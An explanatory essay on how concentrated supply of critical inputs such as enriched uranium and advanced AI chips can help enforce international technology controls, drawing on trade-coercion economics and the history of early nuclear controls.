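# Concentrated supply of critical inputs as a basis for enforcing international technology controls

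## What is a concentrated supply, and how can it support a rule?

States have signed agreements that limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and researchers have drafted similar ones for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state that signs such an agreement can still break it, and there is no world police force to stop that state. Controlling the inputs that the technology needs is a partial remedy. Most nuclear reactors need enriched uranium, and training a large AI model requires advanced chips. Few firms and countries can supply either. Governments with authority over those suppliers can refuse a sale, attach conditions to it, or have inspectors count what leaves the factory.

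Enforcing international technology controls has long been difficult, even when violations are known. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and ran a large weapons programme in breach of it. Dybvik (1992), in *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*, reported that the US government had told Congress and the public about the programme every year since 1984, and had raised it repeatedly with Soviet leaders. Russian officials confirmed it only in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The violations had continued until March of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992).

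Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Those consequences depend on other states being willing to impose them. Several weapons treaties make the United Nations Security Council the last resort, but states rarely exert themselves over cheating that does not threaten them. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observed that Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments had shown little interest in Iraq's.

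Broader evidence loosely supports the same conclusion. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. For other treaties, enforcement provisions were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. The review pools security treaties with agreements on human rights, the environment and shipping, so it offers little evidence about weapons in particular.

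The penalties Iklé had in mind, such as sanctions and military responses, come after a violation. Control over an input works earlier, because a state that never obtains the input has to find another way to build the technology before it can break the rule.

### Critical inputs and chokepoints

A critical input is a good that is needed to build or run a technology and is hard to replace. Its supply is concentrated when a few firms or countries provide nearly all of it. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that others cannot soon bypass. A good can be essential without giving anyone power over its buyers. Data centres, for example, need enormous amounts of electricity, but many companies generate it.

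Governments seldom plan this kind of concentration. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace it to ordinary business. Large producers have lower costs and experienced ones learn faster than newcomers, so most of the trade comes to run through a few hubs. A state can use a hub only if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can give the orders, so a firm's dominance of a market does not automatically give its government control.

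### Denial, conditional supply and observation

Denial means refusing the sale. The usual legal tool is an export control, a law that forbids selling certain goods or knowledge abroad without a government licence. In 2022 the United States began using export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from China. AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models, usually in data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite the controls on chip-making machines as an example of what governments can already do because the industry is concentrated. They add that chips suit denial better than the other ingredients of AI, because a seller can withhold a physical object, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share.

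Conditional supply means selling an input only to buyers who accept rules on its use. Australia sells uranium this way. Under the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia's Uranium Export policy*, a buyer without nuclear weapons must normally belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement in which most states renounced such weapons. It must also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that no one is using nuclear material for weapons. It needs Australia's consent before it passes the material to a third country, enriches it beyond 20 per cent, or reprocesses it after use. These conditions have force because Australia will not sell without them. Conditional supply therefore relies on the threat of denial, but it also gives the buyer something in return for complying, in this case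 uranium.

Observation means watching the few factories that make a thing instead of searching for it among its many users. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Mobile missiles are designed to be very hard to find once they leave the plant, as Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) points out, so the United States counted them at the gate. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how this worked at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. A plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors watched the plant's exits day and night. They could not go inside, but they could weigh, measure and image any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could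 also look into an opened missile canister of their choice. Soviet inspectors had comparable rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

Votkinsk was a state arsenal and not a seller, but the same reasoning applies to traded goods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours tracking AI chips from production onwards, because fewer than 20 plants make them, while a state might build data centres in secret. Counting can stop violations only if someone acts on the count, which is the problem Iklé raised.

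A government may also have one of these powers without the others. Farrell and Newman call the power to cut others off the "chokepoint effect" and the power to watch them the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. In their account, the United States and its allies could do both through the network that carries messages between banks, as long as they agreed. The United States could gather information over the internet on its own, but it had no domestic institutions that could order companies to shut other countries out.

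Buyers can get around a supplier in two broad ways, diversion and substitution. Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a buyer or use that its licence does not allow, as in chip smuggling. Substitution means replacing the withheld input with another supplier's, a home-made version, or a method that needs less of it. Sastry and colleagues note that a developer who cannot get the best AI chips may use larger numbers of weaker ones instead.

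### From uranium mine to reactor

Miners either dig up uranium ore or dissolve the uranium underground and pump the solution to the surface. Both methods produce a dry concentrate called yellowcake. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors use as fuel, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The World Nuclear Association's *How is uranium made into nuclear fuel?* describes the next steps.

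A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant spins the gas at very high speed in tall centrifuges to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, which is fissile, meaning it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most reactor fuel needs some enrichment, though a few reactor types, notably Canada's CANDU, run on natural, unenriched uranium. A uranium bomb needs much more enrichment than reactor fuel does. A fuel fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into a powder, presses it into small pellets, bakes them into a hard ceramic and loads them into thin tubes called fuel rods. Bundles of rods normally stay in the reactor for three or four years.

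Some countries also reprocess used fuel, separating out the uranium and the plutonium that has formed in it. Every step in the chain has a peaceful purpose, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021) stresses, and none proves an intention to build weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing, both covered by Australia's consent rules, worry governments most because a country that masters either could later produce the material for a bomb.

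### From chip design to data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and usually pays another company to manufacture it. The manufacturer needs lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto a thin disc of silicon, layer after layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

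Lithography is part of fabrication, the long sequence of printing, etching and coating that builds circuits on silicon. This section treats it separately because one company sells the lithography machine and another runs it, often under a different government. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the main fabricator of advanced AI chips.

The processor also needs fast access to data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory. This consists of stacked memory chips, made mainly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory into a single unit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count packaging among the chokepoints, since no other company matches TSMC's advanced packaging in scale and yield. After testing, the finished chips go to data centres, where operators connect thousands of them and supply the power and cooling. Many AI developers rent time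 on these chips from cloud companies instead of owning them.

Sastry and colleagues compare the uranium and chip supply chains and find the likeness useful but inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, whereas uranium is what gets processed. A supplier has less leverage over a buyer who already has chips, because the chips keep working after sales stop, while a reactor uses up its fuel and needs more within a few years. Inspectors at a port or border can also detect nuclear material by measuring its radiation, which they cannot do with chips.

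### One state's law, a supplier cartel or a treaty

The same refusal to sell can have very different legal bases. An export control is one government's decision, and it applies only as far as that government's authority extends. US authority extends unusually far because the foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to goods that companies abroad make with American technology. The buyer has not agreed to anything, so it breaks no promise by making the restricted product itself.

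A supplier cartel is an agreement among supplying states to refuse the same sales or impose the same conditions. Its purpose here is security, not the price-fixing usually associated with cartels. The best-known example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. A cartel blocks the buyer's easiest way around these restrictions, which is to go to another seller, but it binds only the sellers.

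A treaty can deny supplies to outsiders in support of a rule that also binds the sellers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention give up chemical weapons and agree not to sell certain sensitive chemicals to states outside the treaty, which Roberts describes as a penalty for not joining. A draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further and also apply to anyone who already holds chips. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

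Koopmanschap and Barten separate three parts of an AI agreement: the rules, the institution that judges and punishes violations, and the technical means of checking and enforcing compliance. Export controls and factory inspections are technical means. A chokepoint can therefore help enforce a rule, but someone still has to write the rule and decide when a state has broken it.

One sale can involve all three arrangements. Australia sets its own uranium policy, but it exports only to partners that have signed a bilateral agreement with it. These agreements set treaty-level conditions that build on IAEA safeguards (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Australia's network of nuclear cooperation agreements*). India, which has never joined the NPT, became eligible through an exception based on a 2008 decision of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The two governments signed their agreement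 in 2014 and it came into force in 2015, but they completed the administrative arrangement required for exports only in 2026 (Power Line, *India and Australia finalise arrangements for Australian uranium exports to India*, 2026).

### An agreed rule or the supplier's own advantage

A supplier that controls a chokepoint can use it for good or bad ends. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. That definition covers both a supplier who withholds fuel from a treaty violator and one who withholds it to win a trade dispute.

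Farrell and Newman open with a case in which the two purposes diverged. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, many of them on foreign firms that might have no presence in America. The sanctions were effective largely because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States. European allies protested, and the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The subject was still Iran's nuclear programme, but the United States was no longer using its financial power to support a rule that the other parties had agreed to.

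To tell the uses apart, it helps to know whether the supplier has accepted the rule it is enforcing and whether a buyer who complies gets the supply. Some cases are still unclear. Australia writes its conditions for selling uranium into agreements that its customers sign, which looks like an agreed rule. But it also "retains the right to be selective" about which countries it will make such agreements with, so a country that is ready to meet every condition still has no claim to the uranium.

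## Why are few suppliers easier to enforce through than many?

A country that rejects Australia's conditions for uranium can try Kazakhstan or Canada, which also mine it. Australia can keep uranium from that country only if the other sellers refuse too. The Dutch government is in a stronger position with EUV machines because if it blocks a sale by ASML, the buyer has no other seller.

### Rivals and stages

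An embargo on an input works only if every company that sells it refuses the buyer, so each additional supplier is another chance for the embargo to fail. Suppose that each supplier refuses with a probability of 0.95 and decides independently. With three suppliers, the probability that all refuse is 0.95³, or about 0.86. With twenty, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so at least one would sell nearly two times out of three, even though each is very reliable.

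Suppliers at different stages of a chain cannot replace one another. A country that wants to make its own advanced AI chips needs lithography machines, design software and high-bandwidth memory, among other things, and having two of these does not make up for lacking the third. If one supplier controls a stage that everyone needs, it can stop production without help from suppliers at other stages.

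Having only one supplier at each stage of production makes a large difference to enforcement, even when suppliers are unreliable. If three rival suppliers each refuse a prohibited sale with a probability of 0.5, independently of one another, the buyer is blocked only when all three refuse, which happens one time in eight. If each is instead the only supplier at its own stage, a single refusal blocks the buyer, and at least one refuses seven times in eight. This makes a rule easier to enforce, but it also lets any of the three halt the trade for reasons unrelated to the rule.

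These probabilities only illustrate the logic, because real suppliers do not decide independently. When most sellers refuse, the buyer will offer more to those that remain, and the last seller has the strongest reason to sell. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe bases her theory of the nuclear market on this kind of competition. Suppliers may also refuse together, either because several firms answer to one government or because a powerful government presses others to follow its lead.

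Counting the governments that decide separately is more useful than counting firms. Of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, two are South Korean and one is American, so two governments could cover nearly all of the supply. The foreign direct product rule can reduce the number further by extending US controls to foreign-made goods.

The United States imposed its chip controls alone in October 2022. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) called this a risky gamble and urged American officials to seek matching controls from other producers, starting with the most important chokepoints and the goods that foreign rivals could most easily replace, a practice known as backfilling.

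### Hirschman and the measurement of dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman, who had escaped from Nazi-occupied Europe, wanted to explain how Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours before the war. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) treat his book as the founding work of their field.

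Adam Smith expected free trade to run through so many small channels that a country need not fear losing any one of them. Hirschman thought free trade could still leave small countries dependent on large ones. He advised small countries not to let any great power take too large a share of their trade, and wanted a multilateral institution to take over some of the economic powers that states could abuse. Political scientists took up Hirschman's book in the 1970s, while economists largely forgot it until recently.

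Hirschman also devised a measure of concentration, now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. In its usual modern form, it is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Twenty equal suppliers score 0.05, three equal suppliers score 0.33, and a sole supplier scores 1.

The index is a poor guide to enforcement near the top of the scale. If one supplier has 90 per cent of the market and ten rivals have 1 per cent each, the score is 0.81. If one supplier has 99 per cent and a single rival has the rest, the score is 0.98. The scores are fairly close, but buyers in the second case have only a tenth as much alternative supply.

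### The last few per cent

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) offers a formula that captures this difference. In its model, a dominant country, the hegemon, tells a foreign firm or government to do something costly or lose access to inputs that the hegemon controls. The target complies only if complying costs less than losing the inputs. That loss is therefore the most the hegemon can demand, and the paper defines it as the hegemon's power.

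The loss depends on ω, the share of the buyer's foreign supply that the hegemon can withhold, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can switch between different countries' versions of a good. When σ is 6, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of one version cuts purchases of it by about 6 per cent relative to the others. The closer σ is to 1, the harder it is to switch.

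A buyer in the model combines the different versions into a basket. After losing some of them, it has to spend more to get the same use out of the rest, even if the remaining sellers keep their prices unchanged. The cost of the basket rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

The term 1 − ω is the share of the old basket that the buyer can still get. The exponent turns the missing share into a cost, which grows quickly as σ falls towards 1. The table gives the result for an input that is fairly easy to replace (σ = 6) and one that is hard to replace (σ = 2).

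| Share withheld (ω) | Cost factor, σ = 6 | Cost factor, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 1.46 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.82 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2.51 | 100 |

For the hard-to-replace input, increasing the share of supply under embargo from 50 to 85 per cent raises the factor from 2 to 6.7. Increasing it from 95 to 99 per cent raises the factor from 20 to 100. A government organising an embargo should therefore care most about the last few sellers outside it, even small ones. It gains little from a broad coalition that leaves out a supplier with a tenth of the market.

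A buyer who wants to depend less on the dominant supplier can use the same arithmetic. If σ is 2 and the buyer raises its alternative supply from 1 to 10 per cent, the factor falls from 100 to 10. Another ten points lower it only to 5. The buyer does not need an alternative as large as the dominant supplier, and it does not become equally dependent on the new supplier, because that supplier still provides only a small share.

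The cost factor overstates the damage to a whole economy, because a country usually makes some of the input at home and spends only part of its money on it. Clayton and colleagues allow for both. In their data, the average country devotes about 5 per cent of its spending to financial services and buys 17 per cent of those abroad. With their baseline settings, which put σ for finance at 1.78, a coalition that withheld 90 per cent of foreign finance would cost such a country's firms about 11 per cent of their profits, compared with about 7 per cent if it withheld 80 per cent. The coalition's power falls by roughly a third, which is a lot for ten points of market share, but the cost factor falls by more than half, from 19 to 8.

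Russia may be an example. After the United States and its allies imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own interbank messaging system and bought less finance from abroad. These countries' share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. From these figures, Clayton and colleagues estimate that the countries' financial power over Russia roughly halved, and they suggest that this may partly explain why financial sanctions after the 2022 invasion had a limited effect. However, the trade data are weak, because statisticians had to estimate many of the missing values, and another dataset shows the share barely falling.

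The model describes the medium run, after firms have rearranged their purchases. In the first weeks of an embargo the damage could be much worse, because factories cannot change suppliers that quickly. Over a longer period the damage could be smaller, since companies that lose an input often start research to replace it.

The formula also assumes that the target is a small economy and that prices stay fixed. China is large enough that if it lost its main source of an important good, it would bid up the price of the other sellers' stock, and some of them would run out. The formula also does not account for buyers who need very little, because it depends on market shares and not on the quantity that a particular violator needs. A weapons programme uses far less uranium than a country's reactors do, so a holdout with a small share of world output might be able to meet the programme's entire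 need.

We cannot tell from an economic loss whether a government will give in. The loss is the most a target would give up to keep its supply if it cares only about money. A government that believes it needs a nuclear weapon to survive may accept a far larger loss rather than give in. Denying supply can still be worthwhile in that case, because it can slow the programme even if the government never changes its mind.

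### American and Chinese power in 2019

Clayton and colleagues used 2019 trade data to estimate how much the United States, China and an American coalition could each hurt other countries by withholding everything they sell. The coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several other allies. The table shows the estimated loss to firms in some of the target countries.

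| Target | United States alone | American coalition | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.2 | 34.0 | 7.8 |
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| Russia | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| India | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| China | 0.6 | 4.2 | – |
| United States | – | – | 1.0 |

The figures are in log points, which are almost the same as per cent when small. They measure lost profits, not lost national income. If profits are a fifth of income, as in one version of the model, the coalition could cost China less than 1 per cent of its income.

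Including allies raises the estimate for China about sevenfold and the one for Russia about tenfold, partly because many of the countries that could replace American goods and services are inside the coalition. This trade data supports the earlier point about rival suppliers. If Europe and Japan ignored an American embargo, China and Russia could still buy from many other suppliers.

Much of the American coalition's power comes from finance, because it often provides 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that a country imports, while nearly all of China's power comes from goods. The main exception is Singapore, a financial centre with close ties to China. The American result is sensitive to the value of σ for finance, which economists find hard to estimate. If σ were 3 or more instead of 1.78, American financial power would shrink quickly.

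These estimates are of very little use for judging dependence on AI chips or nuclear fuel. The main version combines all goods and non-financial services into one category and assumes it is fairly easy to replace. Clayton and colleagues got broadly similar results with 45 sectors, but even there an AI chip shares a category with all other computers, electronics and optical equipment. They point out that a finer breakdown could reveal chokepoints in semiconductors or rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The trade data would then be noisier, and good estimates of σ would be harder to find. China could therefore depend severely on one machine or one kind of chip despite its small figure in the table.

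### Hubs that see and hubs that cut off

Finance became concentrated partly because people benefit from using the same system as everyone else. Farrell and Newman base their theory of weaponized interdependence, with its panopticon and chokepoint effects, on networks of this kind.

Their main example is SWIFT, the organisation that carries payment messages between banks. In the 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank developed a messaging system that it hoped other banks would adopt. Its competitors worried about depending on it, so a group of European and American banks created SWIFT and put its headquarters near Brussels. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year, and nearly all of the banks had come to depend on it.

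Europe hosted SWIFT, a financial hub, but could not make full use of it. Financial regulation in the European Union was divided among many authorities, and the EU could direct SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on sanctions, usually after American prodding. The United States had a Treasury office that specialised in enforcing sanctions, and could threaten foreign banks with the loss of their American business.

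Concentration also helps explain why the United States could watch so much of the internet. About 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic travelled through roughly 300 cables, and many of the largest internet companies were American. Michael Hayden, a former head of the US National Security Agency, called surveillance under these conditions "a home game for us".

When some suppliers do not cooperate, observing supply works better than denying it. If a supplier with 5 per cent of output keeps inspectors out, they can still count the other 95 per cent. A violator would naturally buy from the uninspected supplier, but inspectors would know that it could have obtained no more than that 5 per cent unseen. If the same supplier ignores an embargo, it may be able to provide everything one violator needs, in which case the other suppliers' refusals will have achieved nothing.

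The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye thought that networks would become less concentrated around hubs over time as new connections formed. Farrell and Newman argue that concentration tends to reinforce itself, because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. But they agree that users will leave when the disadvantages of staying become too great, and that frequent coercion gives them a reason to. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a hegemon can gain by limiting its own threats, because other countries then have less reason to leave.

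Some markets never develop a hub. The oil market, for example, has so many sellers and buyers that Farrell and Newman see no single point of control in it, even though the world depends on oil.

### When a large share is not a chokepoint

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) gives three criteria for a true chokepoint. One country, or a coalition of close allies, must hold a near monopoly. Buyers must have no short-term substitute. And the controlling country must be able to do serious harm to the target while suffering little itself.

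The United States is the world's largest importer, but its tariffs give it limited leverage because it takes only about 13 per cent of global imports. A country that loses the American market can still sell to the rest of the world. New tariffs reduced Brazil's and China's exports to the United States in 2025, yet both countries set records for total exports. Supply is far more concentrated in the chokepoints that the United States and China use most. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths.

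Medical masks met the first test but not the second. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China and made less than a tenth itself. When China restricted exports at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, American shops ran out. But masks take little capital or expertise to make, so they were plentiful again by that summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

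Canada's dependence on the United States shows why the third test matters. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports there and cannot quickly redirect its pipelines. But American refineries, power grids and car factories rely on Canadian supplies, and one economist estimated that a 25 per cent tariff would cost Americans about $700 per household. The US government exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff actually in force was 3.1 per cent.

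The gap between the supplier's loss and the buyer's loss is much wider for rare earths. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by US government researchers that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, China would lose far less from withholding its exports than the United States would.

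Clayton and colleagues' formula covers the first two tests through ω and σ. It leaves out the third because it measures only the target's loss. This omission matters for a lasting agreement, because a supplier that loses a great deal of money by refusing sales will be under constant pressure at home to resume them.

These tests apply to a particular product rather than a whole company or industry. Mertens points out in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* that one of a firm's products may be a powerful chokepoint while buyers can easily replace the others. ASML, for example, is the only seller of EUV machines, but it competes with the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon in older kinds of lithography equipment. Mertens traces chokepoints to four sources: international network effects, technological advantages, raw materials found in only a few places, and markets with a single dominant buyer.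 Competitors can eliminate a technological advantage by learning, but not one that depends on where minerals are found.

Market shares can also mislead because they record what buyers chose in the past. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) warns that trade data may reflect habit or preference instead of a real constraint. A company might buy everything from one supplier because that supplier is slightly cheaper, but be able to switch within a month. One company's share can also understate a country's control. Nvidia's 85 per cent excludes other American companies, such as AMD, that design many of the remaining AI chips.

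Dallas (2024) doubts that even a dominant share of chip-making equipment and design software gives the United States as much power as it seems to. In his view, such a chokepoint works only if the supply chain is linear, with no other route to the final product, and the target needs that product for its strategic aims. Cutting off the best chip-making tools might stop a country from making the best chips, but it would not stop an AI programme that could manage with a larger number of weaker chips.

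The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* goes further and objects that the idea became a foundation of American policy before anyone had tested or clearly defined it. Fishman's criteria provide part of a definition, but they do not specify how long the "short term" has to be. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the United States could break China's hold on rare earths in two years, but Fishman notes that a typical rare-earth mining project takes nine years to begin production.

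## What did the early American hold on nuclear fuel achieve?

The United States has dominated two steps in the supply of nuclear fuel. In 1945 it and Britain controlled nearly all uranium production, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, the United States was the main seller of enriched uranium outside the communist countries. That position probably helped keep several friendly countries from building nuclear weapons, but it was already weakening by the mid-1970s.

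### Buying up the ore

Britain and the United States set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy rights to uranium and thorium around the world. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, which can be used in bombs. The Trust's chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project moved tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. In 1945 the Trust persuaded the Belgian government to grant it exclusive rights to uranium from the Congo.

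In a secret letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945), Groves estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium, and about 65 per cent of the world's thorium. Their position was weaker for unmined ore, and Groves thought complete control was impossible. South Africa had 60 per cent of the lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, and Sweden had the rest. The Trust's countries had only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that might be used in ten years or more if cost were ignored, while Russia and Argentina had 65 per cent.

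Groves still considered the Soviet Union badly placed, because it could probably use its poor ore only if it ignored the cost. He told the officials who supervised the Trust that there was no evidence of high-grade Soviet deposits, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. They approved his policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits worldwide.

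Stalin did disregard the cost. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Red Army occupied the uranium mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia that same month. According to the Historical Association, Saxony, just across the border in the Soviet zone of Germany, had the richest uranium deposits in Europe, though nobody yet knew it. Soviet authorities also searched their whole territory for ore and pressed the new pro-Soviet governments of Eastern Europe to supply it (Ichikawa, 2021, *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*). They had some earlier work to build on, and *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the Soviet project back to a Central Asian mine, discovered at the end of the nineteenth century, that produced radium, an element found in uranium ore.

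The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised American intelligence. Buying Congolese ore had given Washington no information about uranium mines in Saxony or Central Asia. Steury's *Dissecting Soviet Analysis, 1946-50* lists the failure to predict the test as the main specific complaint against the CIA office responsible, which closed in 1950.

The 97 per cent figure was a poor guide to what the Soviet Union could do. It measured the output of existing mines at a time when uranium had few commercial uses and prospectors had little reason to look for it. Groves also put the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so a government willing to pay any price could use deposits that mining companies would consider unprofitable. The Trust may still have delayed Stalin by keeping the Congo's rich ore out of reach, but it is hard to say by how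 much.

### A plan for international ownership

The officials who approved Groves's policy saw it as a stopgap until governments could reach a wider agreement. Early in 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants to help design one. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The consultants began from the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so a system that controlled uranium would control every route to the bomb.

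The consultants first considered letting each country run its own nuclear industry under international inspection, and unanimously rejected the idea. Making fuel for power and making material for bombs are largely the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what a country meant to do with the material. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments. Each country would also have a reason to cheat, because it would suspect its rivals of cheating.

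They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run every step they considered dangerous: uranium mining, enrichment, the production and extraction of plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including running some power reactors on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with other material to make it hard to use in a bomb.

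International ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. Under an ordinary treaty, a new uranium mine might be for peaceful use, and inspectors would have to follow the ore to find out. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation from the day it opened. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to preserve a strategic balance, since a government might seize those on its territory.

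The order of the steps favoured the United States. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and explosives last, and the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to hand over its ore while only the Americans had the bomb. The consultants knew that this advantage was temporary. The last part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the change took less than four.

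Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised version to a United Nations commission in June 1946, adding a demand that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, and its diplomats objected that international ownership would override national sovereignty and let the agency hold back a country's economy. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The Soviet Union rejected a second majority report in September 1947, and the commission eventually gave up, as Shils recounts in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*.

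Neither side would give up what the Baruch Plan required. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's history, the United States would not give up its bombs without adequate controls, because it saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have stopped building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The American hold on ore was little use in the negotiations, because Stalin already had mines and a bomb programme of his own.

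### Cheap fuel with conditions

Prospectors soon found uranium in many more countries, but enrichment remained difficult. The wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity, and few governments could afford similar ones. By the 1950s, enrichment was therefore a much better chokepoint than ore.

In 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* (Miller and Volpe, 2022) shows that its aims had much to do with the Cold War, as Eisenhower's government wanted to strengthen alliances and win over neutral countries. Within a few years the government had signed cooperation agreements with forty countries. It offered enriched uranium at artificially low prices, and a state bank helped finance exports. By 1970 American companies had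 built or begun power reactors in eight countries, including West Germany, Japan and India.

Buyers promised to use American supplies only for peaceful purposes and accepted inspections. The reactors gave them a reason to keep these promises. American companies mostly sold light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and need enriched uranium. A country that bought one had to replace part of its fuel roughly every year, and few other sellers could provide the fuel.

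American officials understood early on that supplying nuclear technology and fuel gave them influence over other countries. In 1957 a National Security Council report predicted that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. A government study in 1974 listed "dependence on external supply" among the sources of American influence. Miller (2017) quotes both in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

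Sweden is an example of how cheap fuel could create dependence. It started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme, which would use plutonium produced as a by-product of making electricity. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors running on American fuel would cost less than reactors running on natural uranium. Light-water reactors produced plutonium less suited to bombs, and the American fuel came with American inspections. The United States had kept the fuel's price low partly to encourage countries to choose these reactors. Sweden never began a full weapons programme, and Miller considers its dependence on American supplies a significant reason, though not the only one.

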